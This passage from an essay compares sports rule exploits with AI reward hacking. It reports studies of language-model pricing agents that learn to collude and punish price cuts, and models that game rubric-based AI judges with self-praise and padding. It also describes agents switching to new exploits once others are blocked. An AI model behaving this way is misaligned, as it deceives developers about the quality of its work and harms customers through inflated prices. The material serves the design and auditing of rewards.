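| A seller that often undercuts | 1.49 | Matches the cut in full | Loss |

The figures come from one run of each kind. The second and third models charged almost the same prices and earned the same profits, but only the third would punish a seller that undercut the others. Tran and Yu found this by copying the market partway through, forcing one seller to cut its price and comparing the result with the original. The method resembles the search for returned favours in sumo, except that the researchers could cause the price cut instead of waiting for one.

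The enforcement was weak. Only four of nine models trained against the undercutting seller both kept prices high and made a 10 percent cut unprofitable, and cuts of up to 5 percent were generally profitable. Self-play did not lead to high prices. Failing the constant-sum test thus means that agents can gain by colluding, but whether they learn to do it depends on training. In these experiments, which used only small models in simple markets, the choice of training rival mattered most.

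The models also failed to learn a profitable strategy, which was to stop the undercutting seller with a temporary price war. Each model tried one only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a price cut. When Tran and Yu forced a price war in one response out of ten and trained on the results, every model learned to start them. A model will therefore not always learn a rare exploit that turns up a few times in training. This is only limited reassurance, since a much simpler learning program that tried every price found the price war in 49 of 50 runs, with 30 times as much experience.

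Larger language models can reach high prices without any such training. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), GPT-4 ran five firms that chose how much to produce. The four largest, with 95 percent of the market, produced less than the competitive level, and every firm earned at least the competitive profit. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) repeatedly rewrote the models' instructions to raise profits, without changing the models themselves. Their prices became more stable, and they continued to collude in markets with different demand. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) found that bidders trained by reinforcement learning kept prices above the competitive level in simulated markets, particularly when the network limited how much power could flow. It presents this result as a warning rather than conclusive evidence.

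These findings concern prices, output and profits, and Tran and Yu's work suggests caution about calling all of them collusion. Among the agents they tested without training, most of the apparent cartels came from crude rules, such as choosing certain numbers whatever the currency. Customers pay too much either way, but the remedy differs. A new seller with lower prices would win business from agents that follow a fixed rule, while agents that punish price cuts might drive the seller out or lead it to join them.

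*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested two possible remedies for collusion. Two language-model agents that valued future profits raised prices by 22 percent. When a simpler learning program replaced one of them, the increase was between 2 and 8 percent, because the two kinds of agent could not read each other's signals. The second remedy was to add more language-model agents. Three agents raised prices by 36 percent, more than two did, but four raised them by 11 percent and five by 3 percent. Mixing different kinds of agent therefore has better support than adding one more competitor, although it is awkward for a developer that wants to use its best model everywhere.

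A designer can remove the joint gain by making the rewards constant-sum. Suppose two sellers earn 10 each at competitive prices and 15 each at high prices. If each agent's reward is its own profit, both gain 5 by keeping prices high. If the reward is its own profit minus its rival's, each agent gets 0 in both cases. But an agent that could give up 1 of its own profit to destroy 3 of its rival's would now gain 2, so removing the incentive to collude creates an incentive to sabotage. Ice hockey's 3-2-1-0 scale has a similar drawback, since it removes the reward for waiting but gives a leading team more to protect. The prediction that trained agents would respond to these incentives in the same way rests on an analogy from sport, and these market experiments did not test it.

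### Rubrics, reward models and AI judges

No simple formula can score an essay or a piece of medical advice, so developers combine several measures or ask a person or another model to judge the result. Both approaches have weaknesses that also appear in sport.

If a reward measures only part of a task, the agent may do only that part. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to put a red block on top of a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. They explain that a better reward would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the two blocks to line up, but that designers can easily miss one of these conditions.

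For written answers, many developers use a rubric, a list of criteria for each question that an AI judge checks. A pass-or-fail criterion works like a small threshold bonus, so an answer that mentions a drug's side effects may get the same mark as one that explains which of them are dangerous. Partial marks would spread the incentive more evenly, as a quarter of a point per try would in rugby. But they would also depend more on the judge's discretion, and the proposal is based on an analogy that hasn't been tested.

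Models have learned to exploit the judges themselves. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites He and colleagues, who saw models add long evaluations of their own answers, which led the judge to give undeserved credit. The researchers proposed extra criteria that penalise such tricks, though a model may find others.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem with a simple equation:

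judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias in a judge's score includes a preference for long answers, flattery and claims of correctness. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the score through this bias instead of through quality. Suppose one answer has a true quality of 7, and another has a quality of 6.5 but includes self-praise that adds 1 to its score. The worse answer wins by half a point on average. Averaging a hundred judgements would reduce the noise but not the bias, so the worse answer would win more reliably.

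A trimmed average like figure skating's helps with AI judges only if their biases differ. If nine copies of one model all overrate answers that praise themselves, the trimmed average will be too high as well. If three different models would otherwise give the same score, but one adds a point for self-praise, the mean rises by a third of a point and the lowest score doesn't change. But if the lowest score is the reward, one mistaken judge can give a low reward to an unusual answer that deserved a high one.

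Rewards given by human judges can also be gamed. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that a person rewarded for grasping a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball.

Developers often replace the person with a reward model, which learns from people's judgements to predict how they would rate new answers. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), Gao and colleagues found in experiments that training against a reward model beyond a certain point makes answers worse, as judged by a separate, more trusted model. This gives developers a reason to stop training early, though they would also lose any real improvement that further training would have brought. Other researchers have tried to delay the decline by combining several reward models.

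Developers can also subtract points for length. Suppose a judge adds 0.2 points for every extra 100 words, regardless of content. A penalty of 0.2 points per 100 words cancels this bias. With a penalty of 0.3, another 100 words raise the score only if they improve the answer by more than 0.1 points, so the model will leave out some useful detail. If the penalty starts only at 500 words, padding shorter answers to 500 words still raises their scores. But a real judge may favor length in some answers and not in others, and then no single penalty will be right for all of them.

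*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tested a way of making rubrics harder to exploit. At each step of training on medical and science questions, it removed a random selection of criteria from the reward, using the same selection for all answers to a question so that their scores stayed comparable. It then tested the models on other sets of questions, using both the training judge and a stronger one. Models trained without dropout learned to score higher with the training judge without writing better answers. Dropout reduced this problem, and removing 30 to 50 percent of the criteria worked best. Scores on the original kind of question stayed close to those from ordinary training.

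Dropout probably works by making narrow tricks harder to learn, not by removing the incentive to use them. If an answer's score is the number of criteria it meets, removing 40 percent of the criteria at random lowers a score of 10 to 6 on average and a score of 8 to 4.8. On average, the first answer still scores higher, and an answer that exploits every criterion would still score highest. Skating's random choice of judges was meant to counter vote trading, so it offers little guidance here.

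Dropout also does not fix the faults in the rubric. *RubricArmor* repairs them before training begins, and a developer can use the two methods together.

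## Finding exploits before a rule or reward is adopted

RubricArmor can repair a rubric before training only if somebody first finds its faults. Sports bodies have the same problem with new rules. They can look for faults through proof, simulation or a limited trial, and they can also repair a rule after adopting it.

| Method | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Whether any exploit of a defined kind exists, however unlikely | How likely the exploit is, and anything outside the definition |
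| Simulation | How often an exploit would arise, and tactics nobody has tried | Motives and options that the model leaves out |
| Limited trial | How competitors respond, and whether people accept the rule | Rare events, and tactics that take time to develop |
| Repair after adoption | Exploits that competitors really use | Harm done before the repair |

Kendall and Lenten note that rule changes are hard to trial and that a trial would probably not reveal every rogue case. According to *Should sports involve academia in rule changes?* (2017), they still want sports bodies to study changes first, or introduce them so that researchers can study them before wide adoption.

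### From a yes-or-no property to a probability

A proof can show that a tournament format is open to gaming before anyone plays a match. Dagaev and Sonin's theorem implies that the European qualifiers for the 2022 World Cup were not incentive compatible. But the theorem applies even if only one possible set of results creates a bad incentive, so UEFA could not use it to tell whether the problem would arise in one tournament out of ten or one out of ten thousand. Csató estimated that probability in *Quantifying incentive (in)compatibility* (2022).

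The ten group winners qualified directly, and the ten runners-up entered play-offs for three more places. The play-offs also included two group winners from an earlier competition, the Nations League. These were the highest-ranked Nations League winners that had finished outside the top two in qualifying. A lower-ranked winner therefore gained if a higher-ranked one finished in the top two and no longer needed a place. Albania was in the same qualifying group as Hungary, which ranked above it on the Nations League list. Csató points out that Albania could reasonably have planned to lose both matches against Hungary and try its hardest in all the others.

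The simulation works in four steps:

1. Draw the qualifying groups under UEFA's rules.
2. Simulate every match from ratings of the teams' strength, and work out who qualifies.
3. Find the next Nations League winner in line for a play-off place. If it shares a group with one of the two that got a place, add 100 goals to that rival's score in both of their matches.
4. Recalculate the tables. If the team that lost heavily now reaches the play-offs, count this as a case in which losing pays.

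In about 1.4 percent of 10 million simulated tournaments, some team would have gained by losing. More than half of these cases involved Slovenia losing to Hungary. The draw had only about a 10 percent chance of putting the two in the same group, but when it did, Slovenia had about an 8 percent chance of gaining by losing.

UEFA could therefore remove most of the risk by keeping certain teams apart, as it already does with some pairs for political reasons. Separating 14 pairs chosen by Csató reduced the probability to below 0.013 percent, or less than one tournament in 7,500. Only Slovenia's and Montenegro's chances of reaching the World Cup changed by half a percentage point or more. Both versions of the draw would fail a yes-or-no test, although the one with the added restrictions is more than a hundred times safer.

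The simulation uses hindsight to find opportunities to gain by losing, so the 1.4 percent is not the chance that a team would lose on purpose. Slovenia, for example, would have had to guess the results in other groups. The simulation also leaves out teams that lose in the hope of a gain that never comes. Because it changes only one team's results, it cannot detect a draw that suits both sides, which needs a separate calculation like Guyon's for groups of three.

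### Letting a program learn the new rules

The teams in Csató's simulation have fixed strengths and do not change their tactics, but researchers can sometimes predict a change in tactics from past matches. Kendall and Lenten describe a proposal to hold football's penalty shoot-out before extra time and use its result only if extra time produces no winner, so that one team would always need a goal. Lenten and colleagues estimated from existing matches that the odds of scoring in extra time would triple. Their estimate assumes that teams would respond to the new rule as they had to similar positions under the old one.

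Another approach is to let a program learn the new game. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained a DeepMind system from scratch on ordinary chess and on nine versions with one main rule changed. The system learns by playing against itself rather than from human games. Each trained program then played 10,000 games at about one second a move and 1,000 at about one minute a move. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, helped assess the play.

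One version of chess that AlphaZero played banned castling, the move that takes a king to safety behind its pawns. No one could tell by reasoning alone whether players would attack more because their opponents' kings were exposed, or less because their own were. In AlphaZero's games, the ban was among the four rule changes that produced the fewest draws, as was "torpedo" chess, in which pawns may advance two squares at any time.

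In the simulation, the four versions with the fewest draws also gave White, who moves first, the largest advantages. In torpedo chess at one minute a move, White's average score was 54.0 percent, compared with 50.8 percent in ordinary chess. Chess without castling had only about 40 percent as many plausible opening sequences, by AlphaZero's estimate, so an organiser who wanted both fewer draws and more variety would have to compromise.

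AlphaZero was rewarded only for the result, not for winning quickly or neatly. It occasionally took its own queen in a winning position when the rules let players capture their own pieces. When stalemate counted as a win, it often stalemated opponents it could have checkmated, so the 37 percent of wins that came from stalemate overstates how much the rule would matter to people.

Human players also have aims that AlphaZero lacked. AlphaZero plays each game only for its result, so it would never agree to a quick draw to save energy for the next round, as the Soviet players may have done in Curaçao. A new version of chess could therefore look lively in simulation and still produce many short draws in a tournament. Tomašev and colleagues hypothesize that differences in AlphaZero's results will carry over to human play. At the first tournament without castling, in Chennai in January 2020, 89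 percent of games had a winner. This is encouraging, but it is one event with no matching tournament under ordinary rules.

### A trial that worked, and what it missed

Baseball's pitch clock limits the time between pitches. The umpire penalizes a slow pitcher with an automatic ball and an unready batter with an automatic strike. Major League Baseball (MLB) adopted the clock for 2023 after several years of testing in the minor leagues, according to MLB's *Pitch Timer (2023 rule change)*. In 2021, a 15-second clock shortened California League games by 21 minutes, according to Axios' *MLB pitch clocks could come next season* (2022). A year later, clocks cut the average minor league game from 3 hours 3 minutes to 2 hours 38 minutes, according to Newsday.

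The trials predicted the main effect very well. The average major league game time fell by 24 minutes, from 3:04 in 2022 to 2:40 in 2023 (Associated Press, *Average time of 9-inning game up 2 minutes to 2:38*, 2025), compared with a fall of 25 minutes in the minor leagues.

However, the trials did not lead the league to close every loophole. During 2023 the average game time rose from 2:37 in April to 2:44 in September. MLB (2024) links this to players becoming skilled at getting around parts of the rule, though late-season games may also run longer for other reasons. Pitchers walked around the edge of the mound because the clock did not restart until they stepped onto it. Teams used mound visits, which are meant for discussing strategy, to gain time. Twenty-four times, a pitcher warmed up for an inning and left before throwing a pitch, adding about three minutes each time.

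For 2024 the league let the clock restart without the pitcher on the mound, allowed fewer mound visits and required a pitcher who had warmed up to face at least one batter. It also cut the limit with runners on base from 20 seconds to 18. It had some evidence that players could cope with a shorter clock, because a 17-second clock in the last month of the top minor league's season had not led to more violations. The average game time fell to 2:36 in 2024 and was 2:38 in 2025. Early in 2026 it was 2:42, according to Front Office Sports (2026), but by then the league had also introduced challenges to ball and strike calls.

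Pitch-clock violations in Major League Baseball fell from 1,048 in 2023 to 387 in 2026, according to Meridiano's *Sigue bajando* (2026). Most players have presumably learned to work faster, but the count leaves out delays that stay within the rules. The batter José Caballero, for example, routinely waited until the eight-second limit to look at the pitcher, which the league ruled deceptive. The league still tests rule changes in the minor leagues, and FanGraphs' *MLB To Implement Experimental Minor League Rule Changes for 2026* (2026) reports five sets of them for 2026.

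### A trial that was too small

Baseball's trials covered whole seasons of games, but penalty shoot-outs are rare. The team kicking first won 18 of the 36 shoot-outs that Palacios-Huerta counted under the A-B-B-A order, so the 95 percent confidence interval for its chance of winning runs from about 34 to 66 percent. That range includes the 60–40 advantage the new order was meant to remove. The trial would have needed nearly 200 shoot-outs to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing this advantage from an even contest.

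The result also depends on which shoot-outs are counted. Pipke (2025), in *No Evidence of First-Mover Advantage in a Large Sample of Penalty Shootouts*, found 44 that used the new order, including some from the Dutch cup. The first team won 25 of them, or 57 percent, which is also consistent with either possibility.

The 60–40 advantage may never have existed. An early study of 129 shoot-outs found it, but in Pipke's collection of 7,116, the team kicking first won 50.2 percent. A sample of this size rules out an advantage of more than about two percentage points. Most of these shoot-outs took place after 2003, when coin-toss winners began choosing the order, which could hide an effect. But in a set of 540 from before the change, the team kicking first won only 53 percent.

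In November 2018 the International Football Association Board, which writes the laws of the game, dropped A-B-B-A as an option. It cited a lack of strong support, mainly because the procedure was complex (IFAB, 2018). Palacios-Huerta is surprised that football kept an order he considers unfair. Pipke's larger sample makes the decision look reasonable, although the board did not have that data at the time. The trial could not settle whether the new order was fairer, but it showed that people found it complicated, which no calculation of fairness would have revealed.

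### Repairing the rushed behind

Australian football has had to fix its rule on rushed behinds several times. Rushed behinds are points that defenders concede on purpose to win possession. A 2006 change let the defending team kick the ball back into play without waiting for the goal umpire to finish waving the flags. Kendall and Lenten blame that change for the tactic's spread and for Hawthorn's 11 rushed behinds in the 2008 Grand Final.

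That link is their conjecture. It is plausible because a faster restart makes possession more valuable, and the AFL reports that Sydney coach Paul Roos also connected the problem with quicker kick-ins. But the AFL's figures, 2.0 deliberately rushed behinds per side per game in 2007 and 2.4 in 2008, both come from after the change, so they cannot show whether the link is real. Hawthorn's 11, which equalled the record, drew far more attention than this rise of one per side every two and a half games.

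According to the AFL, its football operations manager, Adrian Anderson, said the league had to address the issue after 13 of the 16 clubs admitted they would keep exploiting the rule. The league considered seven remedies, including bringing back the wait for the flags, and chose to give the attacking team a free kick whenever a defender rushed a behind without pressure from an opponent. It tried this rule in the 2009 pre-season cup, then adopted it for the season.

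MAFL Online's *The Decline of the Humble Behind* reports that part-way through 2009, matches averaged 22.3 behinds, 2.6 fewer than in 2008. The penalty probably helped, but this count includes missed shots at goal, and behinds were already becoming less common. By 2015, rushed behinds had slowly risen to 2.9 percent of scores. AFL (2015) reports that umpires had applied the penalty correctly only once in the previous season, though the league still considered it a deterrent. Defenders may have stopped rushing behinds without pressure, or they may have learned to wait until an opponent was close enough to give them an excuse. Essendon FC reports that the league later tightened the rule again, partly to penalise players who rushed the ball from further out.

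### Expiry dates

A league can make a bad rule easier to fix by giving it an expiry date, as the NBA did with its new draft lottery. The rule's supporters then need enough votes to keep it, whereas normally its critics would need enough votes to remove it. This matters most where rules are hard to change. Before 1994, a rule change in Australian football needed a double majority, which limited the number of new rules but would also have made a bad one harder to repeal.

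An expiry date does not provide the evidence needed to decide well on renewal. The NBA's rules cover three drafts, which may be too few to separate the rules' effect from that of an unusually good prospect. Teams that benefit from the lottery will also vote on renewing it, and those that trade picks several years ahead must guess which rules will apply. The expiry date would be a stronger safeguard if the league said in advance what it would measure and what result would justify renewal. Otherwise the league may repeat the pattern Arias and colleagues found, in which most studies of rules already in force did not report whether the change had met its goal.

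### Testing a reward before using it

Proof is of limited help with AI rewards, because almost every useful proxy is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition. Developers can do more by auditing a training environment for ways to score without doing the task, such as a stored answer or tests that the model can rewrite. They can read the code, or set a task with no honest solution, so that any passing attempt must be a hack. Such faults also occur in production environments, including the 80 hackable ones in Qi and colleagues' 2026 experiment.

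Auditors can estimate how many exploits they have missed by comparing what two detection methods find, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by sampling it twice. METR, for example, found three hacks by searching for suspicious scores and four with a monitor, including two that the search also found. If the monitor catches two-thirds of all hacks, as it did with those three, its four imply a total of six, one more than the five that the two methods found together. Five hacks are too few for a precise estimate, and the true total would be higher if both methods tend to miss the same subtle hacks.

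An audit covers only the faults that someone thinks to look for. A developer can also train a strong model on a proposed reward before adopting it, to see what scores well, as Tomašev and colleagues did for chess with AlphaZero. In one respect this should work better for AI than for sport, because a trial model can closely resemble the model that the developer will eventually train. AlphaZero is an imperfect substitute for chess players because it has none of their other aims.

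However, the trial has to be long enough to reveal rare exploits. If an exploit turns up by accident once in 10,000 attempts, a trial of 5,000 attempts has a 61 percent chance of missing it, and even 30,000 attempts leave a 5 percent chance. The trial model also has to be capable of carrying out the exploit.

Different kinds of optimiser may find different exploits. In Tran and Yu's 2026 market experiments, a simple learning program found a profitable price war that the language models missed, though the program had far more experience. A developer could search for exploits with both, since a simple program can try every option in a small environment and a language model can use its knowledge about the world.

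A third check is to keep one measure out of training. If the training score rises and the held-out measure does not, the model has probably learned to exploit the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found such a gap using a stronger AI judge. The two measures need different weaknesses, because a second judge that also favours self-praise would give high scores to the same bad answers.

A held-out measure loses value each time a developer uses it to choose between rewards. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good versions of a reward, and the measure has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The top version will score about 1.9 points above the average by luck alone. The developer needs another measure that played no part in the choice to find out whether the reward has improved.

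### Correcting a reward during training

If a model starts to exploit a reward during training, the developer can stop, block the exploit and continue, but this may achieve little if other exploits remain. Suppose a coding model uses one exploit in 1 of 1,000 attempts and another in 1 of 10,000. Attempts that use either exploit always pass, while honest attempts pass 20 percent of the time, so each round of training multiplies the odds of either exploit, relative to honest attempts, by five.

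If the developer blocks the more common exploit at the start, the rarer one accounts for most attempts after six rounds, only one round later than the common one would have. Making honest attempts more likely to succeed, perhaps by starting with easier tasks, would slow every exploit. If honest attempts passed 80 percent of the time, the rarer exploit would take 42 rounds to reach that share.

Qwen's agents made this kind of substitution when their developers blocked some of their ways of finding answers online. Their persistence may partly be a learned habit, like the futile searches for answers that Gui observed in 2026. A developer who finds an exploit late in training therefore has a reason to return to a version of the model from before the exploit spread, although this loses the training done since.
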